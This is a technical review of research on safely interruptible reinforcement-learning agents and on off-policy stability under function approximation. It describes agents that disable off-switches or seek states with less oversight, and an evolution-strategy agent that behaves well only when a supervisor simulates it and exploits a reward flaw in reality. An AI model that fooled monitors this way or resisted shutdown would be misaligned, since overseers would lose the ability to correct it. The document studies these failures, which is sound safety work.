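Möhn compared Q-learning with Sarsa(λ) in the cart-pole task, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Sarsa(λ) is a variant of Sarsa that also passes each update back to earlier steps. The cart's position varies continuously, so the learners couldn't keep a separate value for every state. In the interrupted version, an episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 unit to the right, so an agent that learned to avoid interruptions should spend more time on the left.

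Each learner trained for at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes in each version. To make the comparison fairer, Möhn ignored the part of each uninterrupted episode after the cart crossed the line. The table gives the cart's mean position, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Learner | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 (0.450) | −0.116 (0.374) | −0.060 |
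| Q-learning | −0.074 (0.485) | −0.160 (0.394) | −0.087 |

Both learners moved to the left, and Q-learning moved further, the opposite of what a quick reading of the theorem suggests. But the shifts were small compared with the spread of positions, and the behaviour was slow to settle. Q-learning's distribution of positions stayed fairly stable for six million steps and then started to change again. In an earlier notebook, Möhn had concluded that interruptions noticeably influence both algorithms, even though the numbers differed on every run. After fixing flaws in the method and collecting ten times as much data, Möhn declined to draw a conclusion and reported "more questions than answers".

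Even a clear difference wouldn't have been evidence against the theorem. An interruption in this experiment ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. Crossing the line is therefore worse in this environment, and a Q-learner that estimates its values correctly should learn to avoid it. Möhn suggests repeating the experiment with an interruption policy and a rising θ, as the theorem requires.

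### Human intervention in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether human intervention could prevent deep agents from ever causing a catastrophe during training. They defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame, blocked any catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. A second network, the blocker, then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

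In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still played well, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, was harder. An early version of the blocker became unreliable late in training, when the agent reached situations that the blocker didn't recognise. After the researchers corrected errors in its training data, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. In the conference version, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report only the two games in which the blocker prevented every catastrophe.

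These experiments show that deep agents can learn while an overseer frequently overrides them. The agents' scores improved faster than those of agents penalized for catastrophes without being blocked. But the experiments don't show that the agents were indifferent to being overridden. Each blocked action also earned a penalty, meant to teach the agent to stop attempting it. The penalty changes the reward that follows the proposed action, so the theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply.

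The agents never fully learned to avoid catastrophic actions. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, it attempted a catastrophic action about once in a hundred episodes. To test whether randomness in its policy was responsible, the researchers made it always choose its most likely action. The attempts didn't decrease while the agent kept learning, but they stopped when the researchers also switched off learning. During ordinary training, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what a network has already learned. In a Q-table, the low value of a bad action would stay the same until the agent tried that action again.

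### Handing control back

The theorems concern what an agent learns from interruptions, whereas in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad and colleagues study what happens when a supervisor overrides a trained agent and then returns control to it. Their simulated drone has to reach a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. It sees only some of them, and its information is often out of date, so the policy uses a recurrent network, whose memory carries information from one step to the next. Without memory, the policy succeeded in only about 10% of episodes, even with three other aircraft.

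During an override, the network keeps updating its memory, but the observations result from manoeuvres it didn't choose. To measure the effect, Conrad and colleagues ran pairs of episodes with the same starting conditions and the same random traffic, one with an override and one without. They excluded pairs in which a collision happened during the override or within 15 steps of its end, so that the results wouldn't reflect cases where the supervisor handed back control just before a crash.

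With the standard network, the interrupted drone collided after the network regained control in 15% of the pairs in which the uninterrupted drone didn't collide. The researchers then trained three modified networks, each of which also received its last proposed action and a signal showing whether the supervisor had replaced that action.

| Outcome | Standard network | Modified networks |
|---|---|---|
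| Collision after control returned | 0.15 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Mission failed only because of the override | 0.23 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Same failure, with a human operator | 0.65 | 0.21–0.25 |

In the best case, collisions fell by 74% and lost missions by 69%. The human trial is much weaker evidence than the simulations because it involved one operator and 40 interrupted episodes per network. The simulated drones also flew in only two dimensions, and the researchers say more training seeds would make the results more robust.

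An override also moves the drone, so the extra collisions might have come from its new position alone. To test this, the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight and left the drone's position unchanged. This raised the collision rate by 4.6%, so the altered memory caused some of the extra collisions. Erasing the memory when the override ended made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information about the traffic. The overridden drone failed and its uninterrupted counterpart succeeded in 48% of all pairs when the 20 override steps came in one continuous block, compared with about 30% when they were split into four separate blocks of five.

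Even a safe override can make a recurrent policy's next decisions worse, because the policy depends on its memory of earlier states, which the override can alter. A tabular Q-learner doesn't have this problem. The theorem assumes that the current state contains everything the learner needs, so it can resume from wherever the override leaves it and look up the best action.

The training method in this study includes a change similar to the one in Rainbow's implementation. For steps on which the supervisor chose the action, the researchers removed the reward-based part of the actor's update, so rewards didn't directly reinforce or discourage actions that the policy had proposed but not carried out. The critic still learned from the returns of the interrupted flights. The study doesn't measure whether the resulting policies seek or avoid overrides.

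### Few tests since 2025

Direct tests of the proofs' predictions remain rare, and most recent experiments with interruptions were designed to answer other questions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web-browsing agents with changed instructions and measures how well they complete the new task. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tests whether Q-learners learn faster when they are returned to their starting point during training, without updating any values on the reset.

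A simulation in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) is closer to the off-switch environment. An agent called the child can disable its supervisor, the mother, after which she no longer interrupts its rewards. In the versions labelled "stop", the agents often switched her off in all five training runs. In the versions labelled "correction", the probability that they switched her off rounded to zero. According to the paper's calculation, switching her off gives the child more reward when the reward for caring for her is less than about 82% of the child's own reward. The agents' behaviour thus followed the rewards, but the simulation doesn't compare on-policy and off-policy learning.

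Other researchers have prevented agents from disabling an off-switch by changing what the agents learn to pursue. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained a network on the preferences of a programmed stand-in for a human, who never favoured avoiding an interruption. In 100 trials in the off-switch environment, the trained policy never pressed the button that disables the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a similar grid, with a shutdown tile and buttons that disable it. It reports that a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons accepted shutdown when trained on a modified objective. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes deep agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between shorter and longer episodes. In small grids, these agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness. All three results depend on changing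 the objective, so they don't show how an agent with an ordinary reward function would respond.

Some current robotics methods deliberately teach agents to avoid interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, RLIF, that gives a negative reward when a human starts to intervene and then applies off-policy learning. The agent is meant to learn to act so that the human has no reason to intervene. But a policy could also avoid the penalty by preventing the human from intervening, and off-policy learning wouldn't remove this advantage, because the penalty is part of the reward.

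## Is on-policy versus off-policy the distinction that matters?

The results in *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggest that off-policy learners ignore interruptions and on-policy learners adapt to them. Langlois and Everitt (2021) argue in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this rule is wrong. They describe one on-policy learner that ignores interruptions as completely as Q-learning does, and two others that adapt to oversight in different ways. In their view, a learner's response depends on which equation it satisfies at the end of training and whether that equation includes the actions the agent actually executes.

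### The modified-action MDP

An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent executes the action its policy selects. A modified-action MDP adds P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s if its policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call the chosen policy, π, the virtual policy and the resulting executed policy the empirical policy.

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case, in which P_A mixes the agent's policy with a fixed interruption policy and the mixture depends only on the state. In the general model, P_A can depend on the whole policy. A supervisor could run the policy in a simulator before letting it act, or examine a neural network's activations and stop the agent if they look suspicious. P_A can also describe exploration noise, a damaged motor, or errors from compressing a network to fit a small chip.

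One can test whether a learning algorithm responds to modifications by holding the MDP fixed, changing P_A and checking whether the learned policy changes. If the policy stays the same, the agent has no incentive to work around the modification. If it changes, the incentive can take two forms.

- With an adversarial state incentive, the agent gains by moving to states where modifications restrict it less. It might hide from its supervisor or disable an off-switch.
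- With an adversarial policy incentive, the agent gains by choosing actions, or an entire policy, that don't trigger the modification. A network might develop activations that look harmless to the supervisor who reads them.

### Four objectives

In an ordinary MDP, the following four objectives all lead to an optimal policy. In a modified-action MDP they come apart.

Reward maximisation means finding the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ R_t], when the agent acts under the modification. Evolution strategies do this by trying random variations of a policy and moving towards those with higher total reward, without using information about individual states. The solution is the best policy for the modified world, so it does whatever raises the return, even if that means deceiving the supervisor.

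Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′} max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

P_A doesn't appear in this equation. The solution is therefore the table of optimal Q-values for the world without modifications, whatever the supervisor does.

The other two objectives replace the maximum with an average over next actions and require the policy to be greedy for the resulting values. In an ordinary MDP the next action comes from π, but in a modified one there are two candidates:

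Chosen action: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′} E_{a′ ~ π(·|s′)} Q(s′, a′)

Executed action: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_{s′} E_{a′ ~ P_A(·|π, s′)} Q(s′, a′)

The equation for the chosen action again leaves out P_A and has the same solution as Bellman optimality. The equation for the executed action gives accurate values for a world in which the supervisor will keep intervening. But when the agent compares actions in its current state, it ranks them as if it will execute the one it picks, so it accounts for later modifications but ignores the immediate one.

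| Objective | Learner | Reason to seek states with less oversight? | Reason to shape the policy to pass oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, chosen action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, executed action | Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |

The executed-action objective may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and a discount of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. Otherwise, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so a greedy policy would choose it every time. The supervisor would then intervene, which lowers the value of action 3 to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and makes action 1 better.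 So no policy is greedy for its own values. Under Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, Sarsa's average update is still a contraction, so this problem can't occur.

### Why Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions

Virtual Sarsa extends Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, whose target uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy, to arbitrary modifications.

Suppose the agent in the five-square world explores one time in five forever, and operators override half of its moves in S3 and send it back up. The three learners then learn different values for "down" in S2.

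- Q-learning gives 0.90, the value if the agent acts perfectly from then on.
- Virtual Sarsa gives 0.88. It takes account of the agent's own random moves and leaves out the operators' overrides.
- Ordinary Sarsa gives 0.71, because it takes account of both.

Virtual Sarsa thus learns the value of its own policy, exploration included, as an on-policy learner does.

One could object that Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, is off-policy during an override, and restate the original rule as "learners adapt to modifications if and only if they are on-policy with respect to the executed actions". This version correctly classifies Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and ordinary Sarsa. But it puts ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies in the same class, although only evolution strategies have an incentive to deceive a supervisor.

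### A supervisor who simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, to tell these learners apart. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort.

| Place | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
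|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy on the simulated task. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

The researchers trained three tabular learners and an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES, running each 100 times for ten million steps. All 100 of each learner's runs ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment, including the 10% chance of ending up in the wrong place.

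| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent, which chooses reality and completes the task in both places, would earn 1.8. None of the learners settled on this policy. The three tabular learners started with it because of how the program broke ties between equal values, but then moved to policies that earned less.

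Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw when acting in reality, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Only exploration let them learn that exploiting it there was worth 3. Once their policies had learned to exploit the flaw in simulation, random moves still made the simulated agent do something else about one time in 15, and the supervisor then let the real action through. Ordinary Sarsa learned that acting in reality usually ended in an abort, so it switched to the simulation, where nobody intervened.

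The evolution strategy behaved well only in simulation. Completing the simulated task gives no reward in itself, so a learner that values each action separately prefers to exploit in simulation. The benefit of completing the task comes in a different state, where the supervisor no longer intervenes, and an algorithm that compares whole policies by their total reward can find it. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of treacherous turn, Bostrom's term for when an agent cooperates while it is weak or observed and changes its behaviour later.

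They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because their failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed. This advantage depends on the supervisor catching the attempts, and without that check both agents would immediately exploit the flaw in reality. The evolution strategy also needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others, even in this tiny world. The experiment therefore shows that deception can be the optimal policy, but it gives little evidence of how easily a larger system would find that policy.

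### The off-switch and the whisky

The indifference that makes an agent leave its off-switch alone can also make it fail to avoid damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt tested this by adapting the off-switch and whisky environments for tabular learners. They shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two and made the agent's random moves after drinking more likely to lead away from the gold. In the off-switch grid, they added a cell to hold the interrupted robot, so that interruptions depended only on the current state.

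| Learner | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| UH-CMA-ES | Yes | No |

No learner made the right choice in both environments. In the formal model, a supervisor who takes control and a drink that impairs the agent both modify the agent's actions, so an algorithm that leaves P_A out of its objective ignores both. The results are slightly less reliable than those from Simulation-Oversight. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies in the off-switch environment, probably because the learning rate was fixed there. The paper also reports 100 million training steps and 15 runs in one place but ten million steps and ten runs in another.

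There is a way to get both behaviours from Q-learning, which is to record the two kinds of modification differently. Suppose each modification depends only on the state and on the particular action the policy has just chosen, with ρ(ã | a) the probability that choosing a leads to executing ã. The learner can then record a and treat the replacement as part of the world. As *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for noisy actions, the transition probabilities absorb the change:

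P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã P(s′ | s, ã) ρ(ã | a).

In the whisky grid, a Q-learning agent that records the moves it chose learns that "right" often fails after a drink, which gives it a reason to avoid the whisky. If it instead records the executed actions during interruptions, it can still ignore the off-switch when learning. But the designer has to know in advance which changes to its actions are legitimate supervision and which are damage, and nothing marks an unexpected fault as damage. The method also fails when the modification depends on the whole policy, as in Simulation-Oversight.

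Many deep learning systems record the action the policy proposed, even when a safety measure overrides it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, lists 17 general methods that replace an unsafe action or shift it to the nearest safe one. Eleven train on the proposed action, and six of these add a penalty for proposing it. Only two train on the executed action. The survey suggests that proposed actions should suit on-policy learning and executed actions off-policy learning. A Q-learner trained on proposed actions would have a reason to avoid the safety system wherever it reduces reward, just as Rainbow would have had a reason to press the button if it had recorded its proposed moves.

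### Which results depend on a table

The four objectives are sets of equations, and Langlois and Everitt's propositions about their solutions don't depend on how the learner stores its values. If a neural network satisfied the Bellman optimality equation in every state, its greedy policy would be optimal for the unmodified world, just as with a table. The same is true of the chosen-action equation. These statements are therefore the best candidates to carry over to deep learning. But a trained network satisfies such equations only approximately, and the propositions don't limit its errors. Overrides also affect where those errors are smallest, because they influence which states appear in the training data.

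The convergence theorems require a tabular learner. They show that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach the optimal values of the unmodified MDP if the usual conditions on visits and step sizes hold and, for Virtual Sarsa, exploration fades. These theorems cover a wider range of modifications than Orseau and Armstrong's, but they assume infinite visits, which Orseau and Armstrong designed their schedules to guarantee. Langlois and Everitt point out that ε-greedy exploration isn't enough to guarantee these visits when a supervisor can replace the exploratory action.

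Their theorem for ordinary Sarsa is too strong. According to it, if the executed-action equations have a solution, that solution is unique and the table converges to it. A counterexample is an agent that can stop for a reward of 1 or enter a second room. In the room, the supervisor forces an action with reward 3 if the agent's policy is to enter and an action with reward 0 if its policy is to stop. With a discount of 0.9, entering is worth 2.7 under the first policy and 0 under the second. Each policy is greedy for its own values, so the equations have two solutions. The proof doesn't account for the fact that the supervisor's response can change as the table changes. The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still hold, because in the limit both use the largest entry for the next state, which the supervisor can't affect.

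An Alignment Forum summary of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* lists the conditions under which the executed-action objective is stable as an open question. The question matters most for supervisors who inspect or simulate the policy, because their interventions change as the agent learns.

### Where deep learners fit

Langlois and Everitt tested no neural networks, so any deep learner's place in their scheme is inferred from its update rule. The gridworld experiments support this inference for some learners.

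| Deep learner | Closest objective | Evidence beyond the update rule |
|---|---|---|
| DQN or one-step Rainbow, trained on executed actions | Bellman optimality | Rainbow ignored the off-switch and drank the whisky |
| The same, trained on proposed actions | Bellman optimality for a world that includes the overrides | None |
| Rainbow with multi-step returns | Between Bellman optimality and executed-action policy value | With three-step returns, Rainbow avoided the whisky |
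| A2C | Executed-action policy value, with some features of reward maximisation | A2C disabled the off-switch |
| PPO | Similar to A2C | No direct test |

DQN is the easiest to classify because its target contains the same maximum as tabular Q-learning. But building a safety constraint into the target can change that classification. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of DQN in which the maximum covers only the actions that the safety system allows in the next state. The learned values then favor states where the system allows better actions. Multi-step returns also move a learner away from Bellman optimality, because they include executed actions in its target.

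Policy gradient methods are harder to classify. They appear to maximise reward, but Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE behaves differently from every other learner they studied, and left the explanation to future work. Their test used a single choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment reversed the agent's preferences, making the options it favoured the least likely to be executed. The Q-learner and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and earned 0.55. REINFORCE earned the least, −0.54, and split its choices almost equally between the best and the middle option.

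The usual policy gradient formula assumes that the agent's actions come from its own policy. If a supervisor replaces some actions and the agent records the replacements, the update no longer follows the gradient of the reward. If the agent instead records the actions it proposed, and the override depends only on the proposal, the formula is correct again, and the agent can learn to propose actions that the supervisor won't replace. Even then, REINFORCE gives credit only to actions proposed during the episode. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor's simulated run isn't part of the episode, so REINFORCE would have no direct signal that behaving well in simulation leads to more reward in reality. A2C and PPO assign credit in the same way, which suggests that they would learn to avoid oversight that reduces reward but would be less likely than an evolution strategy to find the deceptive policy.

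Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, a drone study by Conrad and colleagues, shows how a training detail can affect PPO's place in the scheme. Although the actor's update left out rewards on overridden steps, actions before the override still received credit for the rewards that came afterwards. This resembles the executed-action objective, which gives an agent a reason to avoid situations that lead to overrides that reduce its reward.

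Conrad and colleagues also extend the modified-action MDP to agents that can't observe their full state, by letting the rule for executed actions depend on the whole history. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests language-model agents on the two gridworld tasks. The agents see the whisky described as an "item" worth 5 points and must discover from experience that it is harmful.

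## Does off-policy learning stay stable with function approximation?

Langlois and Everitt's equations show where a learner ends up if it solves them, but a neural network may not solve them. When states share weights, Q-learning's estimates can grow without limit, even if every reward is zero. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, attributes this to the deadly triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. According to the slides, any two are fine together, but all three may be unstable. Interruptions make the problem more pressing because they widen the gap between the policy the agent learns about and the policy that produces its data.

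### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the instability with a small example. The agent always moves from state A to state B, and all rewards are 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The learner has a single weight w. It estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0.

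Suppose the learner updates only A. The target is γ · 2w, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w[1 + α(2γ − 1)].

If γ is greater than 0.5, every update moves w further from 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and 100 updates multiply it by about 2,200. An update that raises A's estimate raises B's by twice as much, so A's target rises faster than the estimate itself.

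Updates to B counteract this growth. If the episode ends after B, the target for B is 0 and the update is w ← w − 4αw, which multiplies w by 0.6. Updating each state once then multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so w converges to 0.

Updating both states equally often doesn't always keep learning stable. In van Hasselt and colleagues' version, the agent visits B several times for each visit to A. Suppose it stays in B with probability 0.95 and the episode otherwise ends. The average target for B is then 1.71w, close to the current estimate of 2w, so an update of B lowers w by only about 6%. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.017, so w slowly diverges. If the learner instead updates B as often as the agent visits it, about 20 times per episode, w shrinks to about a third of its value each episode.

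In this example, removing any part of the triad solves the problem. A table would store the two values separately. A learner that didn't bootstrap would use the observed return, 0, as its target. An on-policy learner would update B often enough to correct the growth that comes from A.

### Adding interruptions

The following variant is an invented illustration, not a published result. The episode again ends after B, but the agent now has two actions there, both with a reward of 0. The estimate for the ordinary action is 2w, and the interrupting action has its own estimate, fixed at 0. Operators interrupt the agent on a share p of its visits to B. The learner records the executed action, as the proof for Q-learning requires, so it updates the ordinary action's estimate only on the remaining visits.

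As long as w is above 0, Q-learning's target for A contains the larger of 2w and 0, which is 2w, however often the operators interrupt. The expected change in w over one episode, for small steps, is

α[(2γ − 1) − 4(1 − p)]w.

With γ = 0.9, the bracket equals 0.8 − 4(1 − p), which is positive when more than 80% of visits to B are interrupted. With α = 0.1, the threshold is a few percentage points higher. If 99% are interrupted, a typical run of 100 episodes contains one uninterrupted visit to B, and w grows about 1,300-fold.

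Safe interruptibility requires the probability of obeying an interruption to approach 1, so if the operators try to interrupt on every visit to B, the share of interrupted visits will eventually pass 80%. With shrinking step sizes, w grows more slowly but still without limit, because the convergence theorem requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum.

In a table, the ordinary action in B would have its own entry. Uninterrupted visits would be rare, but each would move that entry closer to 0, and no other update would move it away.

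Ordinary Sarsa is stable in this example, despite the shared weight. Its target for A uses the executed action, so with a 99% interruption rate the average target is 0.018w, and w shrinks. Safe Sarsa changes the target so that interruptions don't affect it. If the agent's own policy is greedy, this change brings the target back to 1.8w, and Safe Sarsa diverges as Q-learning does.

Divergence could also change the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent could leave A by another route, with a reward of 1. Once w exceeded 1, a greedy agent would instead choose the worthless route through B, where operators interrupt it almost every time. It would seem to seek interruptions, although its rewards don't favor them.

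The divergence in this example depends on the features and the starting value of w. If the estimates were 2w for A and w for B, updating A would shrink w. If w started below 0, the target for A would be 0 and w would converge. So the example shows that interruptions can cause divergence, but not how often they would do so in a neural network.

### Baird's counterexample

Off-policy learning can diverge even when there are more weights than states. In *Residual Algorithms* (1995), Baird gave a counterexample whose standard version has seven states and eight weights. The value estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the six upper states, with a different wᵢ for each, and w₇ + 2w₈ for the lower state. All rewards are 0, so setting every weight to 0 gives the exact values.

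The learner evaluates a policy that always moves to the lower state, but its data come from a policy that visits all seven states equally often. Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The estimate is then 3 for each upper state and 12 for the lower one. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. If the learner updates each state once from these estimates, each of the six upper states raises w₈ by 8.88α, while the lower state reduces it by only 0.24α. The higher w₈ raises the estimate for the lower state, which raises all the targets, and the weights diverge. Under the evaluated policy, the agent would stay in the lower state and almost all updates would happen there.

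The weights diverge even when the learner uses exact averages instead of samples, so random noise isn't the cause either. They also diverge even though the policy under evaluation stays fixed (Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues, 2018, *Online Off-policy Prediction*), which rules out a changing policy.

### What on-policy data guarantee

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997) proved that linear temporal-difference (TD) learning converges when it evaluates a fixed policy from that policy's own data. TD learning moves each state's value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the linear version, each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features.

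The proof measures the distance between two sets of estimates by their average squared difference, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. Replacing each estimate with its average target brings any two sets closer together by this measure. The features may not be able to represent the new values, so the learner projects them onto the closest values the features can represent. This projection never increases a distance measured with the same weights, so the two steps together are a contraction, like the tabular update.

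If the data come from another policy, the projection uses the wrong weights and may increase the distance by more than the targets reduce it. In the two-state example, a learner that uses only A fits w to A's target of 1.8w, which creates a larger error in B.

The theorem requires that the policy keep visiting every state in stable long-run proportions, that no feature be a combination of the others, and that the step sizes shrink suitably. The shorter conference version by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, also bounds the error of the final estimates:

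error of the limit ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error the features allow.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the learner relies on observed rewards rather than bootstrapping. The learner reaches the smallest possible error with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 and γ = 0.9, its final error may be up to ten times as large. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the learner finds them for any λ.

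Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse. For any sampling distribution that differs from the policy's long-run state visits, there is an environment and a set of features for which the estimates diverge. An interrupted Q-learner has this mismatch because its data come from the executed policy, which includes the interruptions, while its targets assume a different policy.

Sarsa's policy changes during training, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly either. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights of the basic version of Sarsa can't diverge, although they may oscillate forever within a bounded region. The agent's behaviour could therefore keep changing, so the result is much weaker than tabular convergence. Still, it guarantees bounded weights for Sarsa, which adapts to interruptions, whereas Q-learning with linear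 features has no such general guarantee.

Learning can diverge even when the agent follows a greedy policy. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* describes a simple artificial problem in which this happens to many algorithms.

The rule that any two parts of the triad are safe together also has exceptions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a smooth nonlinear function for which TD learning diverges even with on-policy data. They described the function as somewhat contrived and treated the result as a reason for caution with nonlinear approximation, not a reason to avoid it. They left open whether divergence can occur with standard neural networks.

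### How often deep Q-networks diverge

To find out how common divergence is in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tested 336 combinations of settings three times per game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which is long enough to study stability but too short to reach the best scores.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. The paper calls any larger estimate soft divergence. Soft divergence was common, but no run produced estimates that grew without bound. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell below 100 again. In the two-state example, the estimates also grow at first and then converge to 0 if they are changed to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u) and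 the learner can adjust u as well as w.

Plain Q-learning, without a target network, showed soft divergence in 61% of runs. The rate depended on how strongly each part of the triad was present.

| Change in the setup | Soft divergence in plain Q-learning |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one | Fell from 94% to 21% |
| Larger networks instead of small ones | Rose from 53% to 67% |
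| Replay that favours transitions with large errors | Rose from 52% to 77% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to diverge less often, because a more flexible network might behave more like a table. With plain Q-learning, larger networks instead diverged more often, although they still played better. We therefore can't assume that a big enough network will be as stable as a table.

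Soft divergence usually came with poor scores. But some agents with estimates around 1,000 still played well, probably because the estimates ranked the actions roughly correctly. A learner's choices, including whether it avoids interruptions, depend on this ranking and not on the size of the estimates.

The replay result is the closest to interruptions, since prioritised replay and interruptions both change how often each kind of experience appears in training. But prioritised replay favours transitions with large errors, so the agent trains more on its worst estimates, while interruptions remove data about the agent's ordinary actions, however wrong its estimates for those actions are. The experiment didn't include interruptions, so it doesn't show whether a DQN would remain stable as the interruption rate approached 100%.

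Longer returns made training much more stable, but they also include more executed actions in the target, as they did when Rainbow avoided the whisky. Using them for stability may therefore weaken the agent's indifference to interruptions.

### Overestimated and untried actions

Estimates can also be badly wrong without diverging. One cause is the maximum in Q-learning's target, which tends to select actions whose values the learner has overestimated. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, the larger estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. With four actions, the average rises to 0.875. Bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier states.

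A tabular Q-learner can also overestimate, but the error disappears as its entries converge, while a neural network's errors may persist. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If the two sets have independent errors, the average in this example is 0.

Van Hasselt and colleagues separated the effect of correcting overestimation from that of using a target network. Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 61% of runs, compared with 33% for a version that corrected overestimation but still took its target values from the network being trained. Standard double Q-learning, which also uses a target network, showed it in only about 10%.

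The error can be worse for actions missing from the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) called this extrapolation error. The network still outputs a value for an untried action, but that value is a guess based on other data. If the guess is too high, the maximum selects it. An agent will discover the mistake if it tries the action, which it can't do when it learns only from stored data.

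Interruptions create a milder form of this problem. As the probability of obeying an interruption approaches 1, the agent hardly ever tries its ordinary actions in the states where operators interrupt it. Under Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, it still tries them infinitely often, which is enough for a tabular learner's value estimates to converge. A neural network's estimates for these actions may change many times between tries, because updates from other states also affect them.

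Fujimoto and colleagues addressed extrapolation error by restricting the agent to actions similar to those in its data. This restriction would work against safe interruptibility, because almost all the actions recorded in a frequently interrupted state are the forced one. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state world, even a Q-learner with this restriction would learn to avoid s2, as Sarsa does.

### Target networks

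Suppose the learner in the two-state example updates only A and uses a target network, as DQN does, with weight w′. The target stays at 1.8w′ until the learner next copies w into the target network. After 100 updates, w has almost reached that target, so it has grown about 1.8-fold, compared with 2,200-fold without a target network. But each copy raises the target again, and after ten copies w is more than 350 times its original size. Van Hasselt and colleagues also report that a target network slows the divergence in this example without preventing it.

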